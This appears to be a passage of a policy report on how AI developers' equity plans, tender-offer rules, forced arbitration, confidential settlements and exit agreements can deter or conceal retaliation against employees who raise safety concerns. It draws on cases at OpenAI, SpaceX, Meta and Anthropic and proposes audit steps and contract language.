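If an agreement promises a fair price for a former employee's shares, a reviewer should check who determines that price. A withdrawn member had no right to see the company's books. Once a year she could pay an accounting firm to examine the financial statements, but the firm could tell her only whether she had received the payments she was due. Suppose an appraiser working for a company values its shares at $130 while outside investors are paying $210. If the company bought out a former employee at $130, she would lose 38 percent of what her shares could sell for and might never learn why.

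Being forced to sell early can hurt a former employee even if the price is accurate. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in late 2024 and at $852 billion by August 2026. Someone the company bought out at the earlier valuation would have missed most of that rise, although the share price rose proportionally less than the valuation because the company kept issuing new shares.

A former employee who finds her own buyer may still need the company's consent to sell. The agreement banned transfers that would cause legal trouble, such as one that gave the company more than 2,000 holders of record, which can force a private company to register with the SEC. It required the company's consent to every other transfer, without saying when the company could refuse. The seller had to pay the company's reasonable legal expenses even if the transfer never happened. A company may stall a critic's request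 instead of refusing it, so the reviewer should check whether the company left critics' requests unanswered for months while approving others in weeks.

A **forfeiture for cause** clause lets a company take back shares for "cause", which usually means serious misconduct. Few people would object to its use against someone who stole model weights. But some definitions include any breach of company policy or of a confidentiality agreement, so an unauthorized conversation with an outside evaluator would be grounds for forfeiture. The reviewer should check whether the company alone decides that cause exists, and whether it can do so after the person has left.

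SpaceX's *2024 Equity Incentive Plan* gives the board broad discretion. The board determines the fair market value of each award and settles all disputes about the plan. Its good-faith decisions are "final, binding and conclusive" and not open to review by anyone. An amendment cannot impair a holder's rights without her written consent, unless the board decides in its sole discretion that the amendment, taken as a whole, does no material harm. A court could still consider whether the board had acted in good faith, but a former employee would have to sue to get a ruling.

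TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could bar current and former employees from its share sales for dishonesty toward the company or for violating its written policies. This matters for AI safety because xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* allows awards that replace those of an acquired company, but that passage does not name xAI or specify which sale restrictions apply to replacement awards, so an xAI engineer would have to check her own award agreement and the merger terms. Older SpaceX grants also remain under older plans. When the company adopted the 2024 plan, awards covering about 45 million shares were still subject to the 2015 plan.

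### OpenAI's share sales

In May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, in a message that BNN Bloomberg (2024) reviewed. The promise did not rule out excluding former employees from tender offers, which many of them then worried about.

CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two OpenAI tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI's earlier rules also penalized former employees who had joined competitors (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*). That June, OpenAI told staff that it had changed its policy so that current and former employees could "participate equally" in its annual offers.

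The next offer was fairer but still favored current employees. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees who had received their units more than two years earlier could each sell up to $10 million of stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank, at $210 a share. But they held $2 billion of eligible stock, and SoftBank would buy only $1.6 billion. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees had priority, and Goldman reports that OpenAI's rules assured former employees of only $2 million each.

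If every holder had offered all their stock and OpenAI had cut everyone back equally, each would have sold 80 percent, or $8 million for someone with $10 million. Under OpenAI's actual rules, a current employee with $10 million could sell all of it, while a former employee with as much might have sold as little as $2 million, the old limit, which now applied only if demand fell short. Ending the penalty for joining a competitor seems to have been a larger change. Goldman points out that even Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic, appeared to qualify.

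OpenAI's later offers were much larger. In August 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported a planned sale that would include former employees. When it closed that October, more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* puts the individual limit at $30 million, which about 75 people reached. OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, but holders offered only about two-thirds of that, according to Barchart. A rule favoring current staff would probably have made little difference in that sale, because it had room for everyone who qualified.

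In August 2026, current and former employees sold about $7 billion more in shares, this time to OpenAI itself, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites Bloomberg. When the company is the buyer, no outside investor sees the list of sellers or has reason to ask why someone is missing from it, so a reviewer should examine such sales particularly closely.

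None of this shows that OpenAI excluded anyone for criticizing it. A reviewer can check whether a company has done so by comparing the people it excluded with those it invited. Suppose 300 former employees of the invented developer hold vested shares, and 12 of them have criticized it in public. The company left nine of the 300 out of its last tender offer, including four critics. A random choice of nine would include at least four critics less than once in 5,000 times.

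So the company almost certainly did not choose at random whom to exclude, but it may still have an innocent explanation. Perhaps it excluded everyone who had joined a competitor, and critics were more likely to have done so. The reviewer can test this by checking whether the company also excluded people who had joined competitors but had not criticized it.

### What exclusion costs a critic

Omar, an engineer who used to work for the invented developer, has $3 million of vested shares and is thinking of publishing an article about its safety tests. He thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company would respond by cancelling his shares. His expected loss from publishing is:

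0.10 × $3,000,000 = $300,000

Now suppose the company promises never to cancel vested equity, and Omar believes it. He still thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would shut him out of future sales. He would keep his shares, but because he might not be able to sell them for years, he would consider them worth 40 percent less:

0.10 × 0.40 × $3,000,000 = $120,000

The promise greatly reduces Omar's expected loss, but the remaining $120,000 is still more than Ruth's expected loss of $75,000 in the earlier example. Omar may also think exclusion is more likely than cancellation, since the company could quietly leave his name off a list. If he put the chance of exclusion at 25 percent, his expected loss would again be $300,000.

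The 40 percent discount is Omar's own estimate. Someone with large debts might choose a higher figure, and someone with savings who expects the company to grow a lower one. Missing a sale can turn out well. An OpenAI employee who missed the December 2024 offer and sold the following October would have sold at about three times the company valuation. But Omar has most of his wealth in the company's shares and has to decide before he knows how it will do.

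A lower limit for all former employees applies to Omar whether or not he publishes, so it penalizes resigning but not speaking. At constant prices, a former employee with $10 million of shares and a limit of $2 million per sale would need five sales to cash out, while a colleague who stayed could sell the same shares in one. This matters for safety because many critics, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Sofia Liguori, spoke publicly only after resigning.

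### When a developer lists its shares

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that there was no public market for them before the listing. After a listing, a former employee with unrestricted shares can sell them on the exchange without waiting for an invitation to a tender offer, so the company loses most of the power those offers gave it.

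Existing holders usually have to accept a *lockup*, a period after the listing in which they may not sell. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lockups than usual but also planned to let some holders sell in the offering. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found that insiders still had billions of shares locked up after trading began. By November 20 the share price had fallen from $111.50 at opening to $88.30, and holders under a lockup could not have sold at either price.

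A lockup that binds every employee equally does not punish critics. The reviewer should find out who chose which holders could sell in the offering, and whether the company has a say in releasing anyone from the lockup early, because a company could use either decision to reward loyal people.

When a company lists its shares, American securities rules also require it to file its charter, bylaws and main equity plans with the registration statement, which is how SpaceX's plans became public. Companies often file their standard award agreements too. They generally don't have to file an ordinary employee's signed grant, the terms of old tender offers, or the exit agreements of people who were not executives. A reviewer still needs access to the company's files because these documents are the most likely to show that the company treated one person differently.

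After a company goes public, it can still cancel unvested equity when it fires someone and enforce any forfeiture clause in its equity documents. SpaceX amended its plan in preparation for public trading but kept the sentence that makes the board's good-faith decisions final.

### Narrowing the powers

Companies have ordinary reasons for most of these terms. Few of the reasons require a power as broad as the one in the contract.

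| Power | What the company needs it for | A narrower term |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation and forfeiture | Recovering equity from people who commit fraud or steal secrets | A short list of serious acts, with a court or arbitrator deciding whether one occurred |
| Repurchase | Limiting the number of shareholders | A fixed period after departure, the same for everyone, at the price of the latest sale to outside investors |
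| Exclusion and sale limits | Sharing out limited demand, and keeping current staff | The same eligibility rules for everyone, with equal percentage cuts if demand falls short |
| Transfer approval | Avoiding legal trouble, and keeping competitors from buying in | A published list of reasons for refusal, and a deadline for replying |
| Board discretion | Correcting mistakes and dealing with events that nobody foresaw | Written reasons for any decision that affects one holder |

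Keeping current staff is the hardest of these purposes to reconcile with equal treatment. Letting current employees sell more shares than former employees gives people a reason to stay, and retention is a legitimate goal. New grants that vest over time would also encourage people to stay, without reducing the value of what former employees have already earned. But new grants dilute other shareholders, so a company may reasonably prefer a modest difference in sale limits. If so, it should set the difference in advance and apply it to every former employee.

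A company that wants to keep its broad powers can at least promise not to use them against critics. The invented developer could add this to its equity plan:

> The Company shall not cancel, repurchase or restrict the sale of vested equity, or exclude its holder from any sale, because the holder criticized the Company or made a disclosure that the Company's reporting policy permits. If the Company treats a holder less favorably than others with the same kind of equity, it shall give that holder its reasons in writing within ten days.

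The second sentence is there because motives are hard to prove. It requires the company to commit to a reason early, rather than exclude Omar from a sale and think of a reason only when he sues. A reviewer can then check whether the company treated other people in the same position the same way.

A company might object that a dishonest employee could publish criticism just before it fired her, then claim that it took her shares in retaliation. The wording does not protect her if the company can prove theft or fraud. She could still dispute the company's motive, so an arbitrator or an independent board committee should decide before the company cancels any shares. This would delay a few justified forfeitures, but the company would lose little because it could freeze the disputed shares in the meantime.

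## Arbitration and confidential settlements that hide past retaliation

Omar, the hypothetical engineer who estimated a 10 percent chance of losing his shares, had little to base that figure on. The best evidence would be how the company treated the last few people who criticized it, but arbitration and confidential settlements can hide this from both him and a reviewer.

Suppose the invented developer had fired Ruth a month after she reported that a simple trick defeated a model's safeguards, and she believed the report was the reason. Her arbitration agreement would keep the claim out of court, but she could usually still tell people about it, since arbitration is private but not automatically secret. But if the company paid her $400,000 to settle and both sides promised silence, no arbitrator would decide whether it had retaliated, and her personnel file might say only that she left by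 mutual agreement. An engineer who joined her old team a year later would find no lawsuit, and the company could truthfully tell a reviewer that it had never been found liable for retaliation.

### When an employer can insist on arbitration

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes an arbitration agreement as enforceable as any other contract and overrides state laws that single out such agreements. California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023. Since 2002, Congress has made some exceptions for agreements that people sign before a dispute arises.

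| Claim | Can the employer require arbitration in advance? | Who can use the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation under California law, including SB 53 | Usually yes | Most California staff who report lawbreaking, and covered employees who report catastrophic risks |
| Retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No | Mainly staff of listed companies who report fraud |
| Retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act | Yes, according to the appeals courts that have decided the question | People who reported to the SEC |
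| Sexual harassment or assault | Not if the worker prefers court | Anyone whose dispute arose on or after March 3, 2022 |
| Retaliation under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | AI staff and contractors, if Congress passes it |

Even under the general rule, a worker can challenge an agreement on ordinary contract grounds, such as duress or gross unfairness, but results vary. In January a California state judge refused to send a former Meta engineer's discrimination suit to arbitration (Kim, 2026, *Meta Can't Arbitrate Suit Alleging Bias Against White Workers*). In August a federal judge said arbitration was probably a better fit for the claims of other former Meta employees, who say the company used AI to pick disabled workers for layoffs (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

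Because Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank treat arbitration differently, a single dispute can be split between court and arbitration. When Erin Daly sued Citigroup for retaliation under both acts, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that her Dodd-Frank claim had to go to arbitration. Her Sarbanes-Oxley claim could stay in court, but she lost it because she had not first completed the Labor Department's complaint process. Dodd-Frank offers double back pay, so an employer can use arbitration to keep the more valuable claim private.

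Sarbanes-Oxley rarely helps employees of private developers. It began to cover Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares in November 2026, but only for reports of fraud and securities violations, not for reports of danger as such.

Several courts have applied the harassment exception to a worker's whole case when only part of it concerns sexual harassment. An engineer who plausibly alleges both harassment and retaliation for a safety report might therefore keep both claims out of arbitration.

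Sayidali and colleagues count the ban on advance arbitration clauses among the strengths of the federal AI whistleblower bills. The ban would let an engineer at a private developer bring a claim about a dangerous model in a public forum. She could probably still settle a month later and promise silence, but the complaint she had filed would normally remain on the public record.

An arbitration agreement binds only the people who made it. A government agency can still investigate the same facts or bring its own case.

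### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, to arbitration. The company, then called Facebook, had fired her in August 2017. Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges in her *Complaint* that her supervisor had sexually harassed her and that Facebook fired her while she was still gathering evidence for investigators. Meta's spokesperson has said that the company fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

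A Facebook whistleblower signed a severance agreement two weeks after her dismissal. It banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, required disputes to go to the American Arbitration Association, and barred her from recovering money from any claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. She says she had to sign to keep her health coverage and to seek repayment of more than $300,000 in business expenses. Meta says she agreed to arbitrate when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

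Meta filed its claim on March 7, 2025, four days before Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, went on sale in the United States. An emergency arbitrator ruled for Meta on March 12, finding that it would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing, and she says Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address. The publisher attended and successfully argued that it was not bound by a severance agreement it had never signed. The book therefore stayed on sale, but the ruling barred its author from promoting it or criticizing Meta, "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false".

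American courts almost never issue such an order so quickly, because the First Amendment makes judges very reluctant to ban speech before deciding whether it is unlawful. Wynn-Williams argues that Meta used arbitration to get what no court could have given it. Meta's reply that she agreed to this is somewhat persuasive, since people can sign away a right to speak. But the order also goes beyond the agreement, which restricted her comments and left room for some good-faith opinions. The order forbids "promoting" an entire book without defining the word.

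The effects of that vagueness became clear in 2026. In March, Meta asked a second arbitrator to fine her $1,500 for each alleged violation, on top of the $50,000 per breach it was already seeking under the agreement. She says the events Meta cited were talks on subjects such as digital warfare, and that she mentioned neither Meta nor the book at them. In April the arbitrator said she would probably violate the order if she appeared anywhere she should know her book would be on sale. She sat silently through her panel at the Hay Festival in May, and Meta asked for further sanctions over that appearance.

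According to Wynn-Williams, the emergency arbitrator suggested that she could not have informal discussions with American or European legislators because they might repeat her statements in public. She testified to the US Senate nine days later. A carve-out for formal testimony may therefore not cover the informal conversations that usually precede it.

She sued Meta in federal court on June 25, 2026, and at a hearing in August asked the judge to throw out the order. One of her arguments relies on the 2022 harassment exception, which does not clearly cover her case. The alleged harassment ended in 2017, and the company, not the worker, brought the claim, although the dispute over the book arose after the exception took effect. Labor-law experts told KQED in 2025 that federal and California law protected the book and its author. Federal labor law mostly excludes supervisors, which may be why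 she states repeatedly in her complaint that she needed approval to hire people and spend money.

The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams was still in force in late November. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* describes how she had to avoid speaking directly about her own experience when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on November 26. The second arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October, but no result was public by early December. Meta disputes the accuracy of her book and calls her lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies (Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective*, 2026).

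In *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, Wilkins (2026) quotes the former employee on the clause's effect: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them." He says she signed the clause when she joined, but the text in her complaint comes from the severance agreement.

This arbitration is unusually well documented, partly because Meta posted the emergency order on its website. Companies can publicize the arbitrations they win and can often keep quiet about those they lose or settle, so the ones the public hears about are a poor guide to the rest.

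### Finding the cases

A reviewer should ask the legal department for every demand letter, agency charge, arbitration and lawsuit from a current or former worker. Asking only for "retaliation cases" would let the department decide which cases count as retaliation. The reviewer can then compare the department's list with other records.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
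| Payments ledger and payroll | Settlements that the company paid itself | Payments by an insurer, or in shares |
| Notices to the company's insurer | Claims from the day a demand letter arrived | Small claims that the company never reported |
| Personnel exits | People who left soon after raising a concern | Disputes with people who stayed |
| Arbitration providers' published data | Cases that reached a provider | Claims that settled before anyone filed |
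| Court and Labor Department records | Lawsuits and Sarbanes-Oxley complaints | Most of what went to arbitration |

Insurance notices are particularly useful because a company that reports a claim late may lose its coverage. This gives it a financial reason to report even claims it would prefer not to disclose.

Section 1281.96 of California's Code of Civil Procedure requires arbitration providers to publish details, at least quarterly, of each *consumer arbitration* of the past five years. The term includes employment cases in which the worker had to accept an arbitration clause that the employer drafted. Each entry names the employer, the arbitrator and any lawyer for the worker. It also gives the worker's pay band, the main dates, the amount of any award, and how the case ended, such as by settlement, withdrawal or award. It doesn't name the worker or describe the dispute beyond "employment",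 so readers can't tell a retaliation claim from a dispute over a bonus. The law may not cover clauses that a senior person negotiated individually, or cases before an arbitrator who works without a provider.

The earlier ledger search found 15 of the hypothetical developer's 25 settlements. Suppose the insurer paid six of the other ten, payroll recorded three as severance, and one involved no cash because the company let the worker keep unvested shares. The arbitration providers' public files list 11 employment cases involving the developer. Eight settled, two were withdrawn, and one ended in an award for the company. The reviewer can match the eight to entries on the legal department's list by date and lawyers' names. The reviewer should also look for payments around the dates of the two withdrawals, since a worker who settles may simply withdraw her claim. The other 17 settlements never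 reached a provider, so the public files alone would have revealed about a third of the 25.

### Matching concerns, exits and payments

The next step is to find out which of the 25 people had raised a concern before the dispute. The hotline log is not enough, because many people tell a manager instead. The best single source is usually the demand letter from the worker's lawyer, which says what she reported and what she thinks the company did about it. Safety-review minutes and emails can then confirm or contradict the letter. Suppose the files divide like this:

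| What the file shows | Settlements |
|---|---|
| Dispute over pay or contract terms, with no earlier concern found | 14 |
| Complaint of discrimination or harassment | 6 |
| Safety concern, then an exit within six months | 3 |
| Safety concern, then an exit more than two years later | 1 |
| Demand letter missing | 1 |

The three quick exits deserve the closest reading.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C |
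|---|---|---|---|
| First criticism in the personnel file | 17 days after the report | Two months before the report | None |
| Exit | Dismissal after six weeks | Dismissal after three months | Layoff with 40 others after five months |
| Payment | $450,000, from the company | $60,000, recorded as severance | $300,000, from the insurer |
| What to check next | Who wrote the criticism, and whether they knew of the report | Whether the company dismissed others with similar warnings | Who chose the 41 people, and when |

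Engineer A's file looks the worst, because A's reviews went from good to bad within three weeks of the report. Engineer B was already in trouble, though the company might have kept B on without the report. The layoff gives the company an innocent explanation for engineer C's exit, unless someone added C to the layoff list late.

The payments are weaker evidence than the dates. If defending a case through a full hearing costs $300,000, a company might reasonably pay that much to end a claim it expected to win. A payment well above the likely cost of defense suggests that the company saw a real chance of losing or badly wanted the employee to stay silent.

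Settlements also cover only people who made a claim. To look for those who left without making one, the reviewer can compare exit rates. Suppose 60 employees raised a safety concern under their own names in the past five years, and six of them, including the three engineers, left within six months of doing so. The developer lost 600 people over the same five years. If it had employed 4,000 people throughout, about one of the 60 would have left in any six months. If its staff had averaged 2,000 as it grew, about two would have. Six is well above both figures, but people who think their employer is reckless also have more reason to resign, so the reviewer should count dismissals and resignations separately.

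### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Four disputed dismissals at OpenAI show how far this kind of matching could go in a real case. Sayidali and colleagues describe the first, the firing of a senior safety executive in January. The company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in the autumn, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both their accounts and the company's.

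| Person | Worker's account | OpenAI's account | Records to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety executive | OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections to a risky launch and her child-safety concerns; she denies discriminating against anyone | She discriminated against a male employee, and her concerns had nothing to do with it | The date of the discrimination complaint, and the investigation file |
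| Balesni | OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups; he says he never shared company secrets | Repeated violations of information policies | His messages, and the terms of the outside groups' access |
| Korbak | OpenAI told him it was about how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing | The same | The same, plus any notes of the exit call |
| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email; she says she once needed the access and could not get it removed | The same | Access logs, and her requests to the IT department |

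OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Wang's case would be the easiest to check. Logs should show whether she opened the executive's messages after she no longer needed them, and IT tickets should show whether she asked to have her access removed. If she did read the messages, the reviewer would still want to know how OpenAI had treated others who did the same. For Balesni and Korbak, the outcome depends on what they told METR and what OpenAI had authorized them to tell it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation, but that role didn't necessarily allow him to share everything.

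OpenAI says it dismissed the workers after a "thorough investigation" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). That investigation should have left a dated file, even if the workers received nothing in writing. A reviewer could use the file to check whether the investigation began before or after the workers raised their concerns, who asked for it, and whether anyone had decided to dismiss them before it ended.

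None of these records would prove a motive. A company that wants to fire a critic can wait for a genuine violation, so evidence of misconduct doesn't rule out retaliation. A dismissal soon after a complaint doesn't prove retaliation, either. Sayidali and colleagues say of the January case that almost no one can prove it was retaliation, and a reviewer without the power to compel testimony would have the same difficulty. The reviewer could report the sequence of events, any difference in treatment and any missing records, without concluding why the employee was dismissed.

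### Keeping the benefits of a private settlement

Workers often want privacy as much as the company does. A public retaliation case can take years, expose medical records and poor performance reviews, and turn up when future employers search for the worker's name.

Secrecy can also raise the price. Suppose Ruth had a 40 percent chance of winning $800,000 at a hearing that would cost her $100,000 and the company $300,000. On average, going ahead would be worth $220,000 to her and cost the company $620,000:

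0.40 × $800,000 − $100,000 = $220,000

0.40 × $800,000 + $300,000 = $620,000

Any settlement between those figures leaves both sides better off. If the company would pay another $100,000 for silence, the upper limit rises to $720,000, and Ruth may get part of the increase. Her former colleagues, who have no say in the deal, lose out because they know less about what happens to someone who reports a danger.

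In this example, a ban on secret settlements would reduce Ruth's settlement by at most $100,000, because the company would still save money by settling. But some companies might fight in arbitration instead, where the case would stay out of public view anyway. A ban on secret settlements therefore works better alongside a limit on forced arbitration.

California already bars settlements from hiding the facts of many harassment and discrimination claims that a worker has filed in court or with an agency. The settlement can still hide the amount and, if the worker asks, her identity. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in November to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they choose, even after signing an NDA. Bot Mutiny reports that Wynn-Williams welcomed this and asked him to make it retrospective. As described, neither rule would cover an engineer whose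 dispute was only about an unsafe model.

A developer can apply the same compromise to safety disputes by contract. The invented developer could put this in every settlement:

> Either party may show this Agreement and the documents in the dispute to a board committee, a government agency or an independent reviewer. A reviewer shall not publish Employee's name or the amount paid. Employee may discuss the underlying facts, except trade secrets, with anyone. The Company shall keep Employee's identity confidential if Employee asks.

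It could also let workers choose between court and arbitration after a dispute arises. Those who value privacy or speed could still choose arbitration.

The company can count these cases by keeping a register with a coded entry for each claim. Each entry would record when the person raised a concern and with whom, when they left, how the case ended, and a range for the payment. The board should see the register, and the company can publish yearly totals. With only three or four safety cases in five years, even a total might identify someone, so the published figures may have to combine several years or leave out the team and office.

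For the 25 existing settlements, the company can write to each worker's lawyer, waiving its own right to keep the settlement secret from reviewers and asking whether the worker will do the same. Engineer A may refuse, and the reviewer should respect that, but the register could still count the case.

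## Comparing what agreements say with what departing employees are told

A separation agreement whose wording passes every test can still come with a short deadline, a worrying phone call or a *side letter* (a short separate agreement that adds to or changes the main one). A company can also apply an agreement more leniently than it is written, as Google says it does with its lifetime ban on criticism. To detect either kind of gap between text and practice, a reviewer has to find out what happened to particular people.

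Suppose the invented developer has repaired its template. The new version has a broad carve-out, no nondisparagement clause and a recommendation to see a lawyer, and company policy gives everyone 21 days to sign. Ruth's exit could still have gone like this:

| Day | What happened | Where the record is | What company policy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | Ruth resigned | Her email | Nothing yet |
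| 4, Thursday | A personnel officer called her for 12 minutes | Phone log, with no notes | The officer recommends a lawyer |
| 5, Friday | She received the agreement and a covering email that gave her seven days | E-signature service, email | 21 days |
| 8, Monday | She asked for two more weeks to find a lawyer, and nobody replied | Email | Staff grant reasonable extensions |
| 9, Tuesday | Her manager wrote that the money would be gone unless she signed by the next day | Chat | Managers do not discuss the offer |
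| 9, Tuesday | A colleague in finance wrote that people who "leave on good terms" usually get into the next share sale | Chat | Nobody links share sales to conduct |
| 10, Wednesday | Ruth signed | E-signature service | |

A reviewer who read only the signed agreement would have found nothing wrong. The manager may have wanted to close a budget, and the colleague may have meant to be reassuring. But Ruth has $1.5 million in shares she can sell only when the company lets her, and she would now have good reason to think criticizing the company could keep her out of the next sale.

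### Rebuilding an exit

The reviewer can reconstruct each exit in six steps:

1. Choose the leavers, some at random and some because they worked on safety, had raised a concern or refused to sign.
2. Collect every message from first notice to last contact, including chat, texts on work phones, call logs and letters from the equity administrator.
3. Compare the packet the company sent with the template it had approved at the time, along with the covering email, attachments and any side letter.
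4. Log each deadline, each request for more time and the answer to it, each statement about equity, and any advice for or against seeing a lawyer.
5. Read the scripts, training slides and stock replies that personnel staff use.
6. Interview the leaver, if he or she is willing.

At three hours each, all 600 exits would take 1,800 hours. A random 29 and another 15 chosen for risk would take 132.

Phone calls are hard to review because usually nobody keeps notes, but the messages around a call can still be informative. If a personnel officer answers most questions by email but writes "let me call you" whenever someone asks about shares, the reviewer should ask why. The officer may find such conversations easier by phone, or someone may have told them not to put the answer in writing.

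Scripts show what the company wanted its staff to tell departing employees, but staff may tell them something else. The reviewer can ask five personnel officers separately, "What happens to my shares if I don't sign?" If the right answer is "nothing" and two officers say they would have to check with the legal department, some employees have probably left worried about their shares.

Side letters need careful reading because those that deter criticism often don't mention it. A company might pay a departing engineer $5,000 a month as an occasional adviser for as long as "the relationship remains constructive". She would expect the payments to stop if she published criticism of the company.

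When a company claims that it is more lenient in practice than its agreements are on paper, the reviewer should ask how many people that leniency has helped. Suppose that before the repair, 11 of the invented developer's 600 departing employees asked it to remove the nondisparagement clause, and it agreed for nine. The company could truthfully say that it usually removes the clause on request, even though the other 589 never asked, perhaps because nobody had told them they could.

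If a personnel officer says of a clause, "We never enforce that," an employee who then signs the agreement might not be able to rely on the remark in court. Most separation agreements contain an *integration clause*, under which the signed text replaces everything the two sides said beforehand.

### Legal minimums for time and wording

A reviewer can use three American rules to assess how a company handles an employee's departure. None of them is about AI safety, and each leaves out some of the relevant people or subjects.

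| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Workers Benefit Protection Act | Workers aged 40 or over whom an employer asks to waive age-discrimination claims | 21 days to consider, or 45 in a group program, and seven days to revoke | A breach undoes only the waiver of age claims |
| California Government Code section 12964.5 | Employees of any age who receive a separation agreement | Notice of the right to a lawyer, at least five business days to consult one, and freedom to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace | Lawful dangers fall outside it |
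| *McLaren Macomb* (2023) | Most private-sector employees who are not supervisors or managers | No offer of severance terms broad enough to deter workers from acting together over working conditions | The labor board may soon overrule it |

The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, a federal law, requires the employer to advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer, and to give her something of value beyond what she is already owed. An offer to let her keep vested equity would probably fail the second requirement. She may sign before the 21 days are up, but the employer may not pressure her to do so by threatening to withdraw the offer early. Nobody can shorten the seven days she has to change her mind.

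In *Oubre v. Entergy* (1998), a worker had signed a release after getting only 14 days to consider it and no period to revoke it. The Supreme Court let her sue for age discrimination without first returning her severance pay. The rest of such an agreement, including a ban on criticism, may still be enforceable. The Act is therefore more useful to a reviewer as a standard of fairness than as a protection for critics. A company can reasonably give everyone 21 days, since employees under 40 need as much time to find a lawyer as older ones do.

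Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code forbids a separation agreement from stopping an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she reasonably believes is illegal. If the agreement restricts what she may say about workplace conditions, it must also contain a sentence, close to one the statute supplies, telling her that she may disclose such acts. The reviewer can search for that sentence, and its absence from a California agreement with a nondisparagement clause is easy to prove. The section exempts some negotiated settlements of discrimination and harassment claims that a worker has already filed.

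Five business days is a low minimum. The seven-day deadlines in some of OpenAI's exit papers would normally have met it, unless a public holiday fell in the week. The deadline in Ruth's covering email met it too. But her manager's message violated the same section, which also bars an employer from getting an early signature by threatening to withdraw the offer. If Ruth was 40 or over, the deadline and the threat also undermined her waiver of age claims.

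The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that protects workers who act together over pay and conditions. In *McLaren Macomb*, it held that an employer can break the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. The decision was still in force in April 2026, when the NLRB (2026) unanimously found that a Texas company, Prime Communications, had violated the law with such terms. Two of the three members said they were applying the decision as existing precedent and would be open to reconsidering it.

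The Board traditionally overrules a precedent only with three votes, and the Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported. On August 26 the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked it to revisit a list of earlier decisions. According to the law firm Benesch, she is arguing in *Valley Radiology* that the Board should overrule its 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb*. The first precedent the new majority reversed concerned workers' leeway for angry outbursts (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). A reviewer should check for a decision in *Valley Radiology* before citing *McLaren Macomb*.

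*Valley Radiology* shows why unsigned offers matter. According to an administrative judge's decision published by the NLRB, an employer offered to forgive what a departing doctor still owed on a signing-bonus loan if she waived various employment rights. She never replied or signed. A review of only signed agreements would have missed this offer, although under *McLaren Macomb* the offer alone can be a violation.

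If the Board overrules the decision, it may return to something like its earlier, more lenient test. *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, the Sixth Circuit's 2024 appeals ruling, recounts that a judge had applied that test to the hospital's agreements and found the terms lawful. The agreements were voluntary, went only to people who had already lost their jobs, and did not affect benefits they had already earned. OpenAI's exit papers put earned equity at risk, so they might have failed even the lenient test.

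*McLaren Macomb* is also poorly suited to many safety concerns. In the same week as the Prime Communications decision, the Board upheld the dismissal of a claim that an employer had unlawfully fired someone for emailing an outside organization to object to a planned mural that they considered racially offensive. The Board agreed that the email was not for workers' mutual aid or protection. An engineer who warned outsiders about a dangerous model without mentioning working conditions could face the same objection.

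### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's case in 2024 shows how a harmful clause can reach some departing employees while most employees never see it. At the end of June, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit papers became public, Oliver Habryka posted about Anthropic on LessWrong, a discussion site he runs that many AI safety researchers read. He wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticize it or reveal the promise. He said he was relying on private information and would not describe it further.

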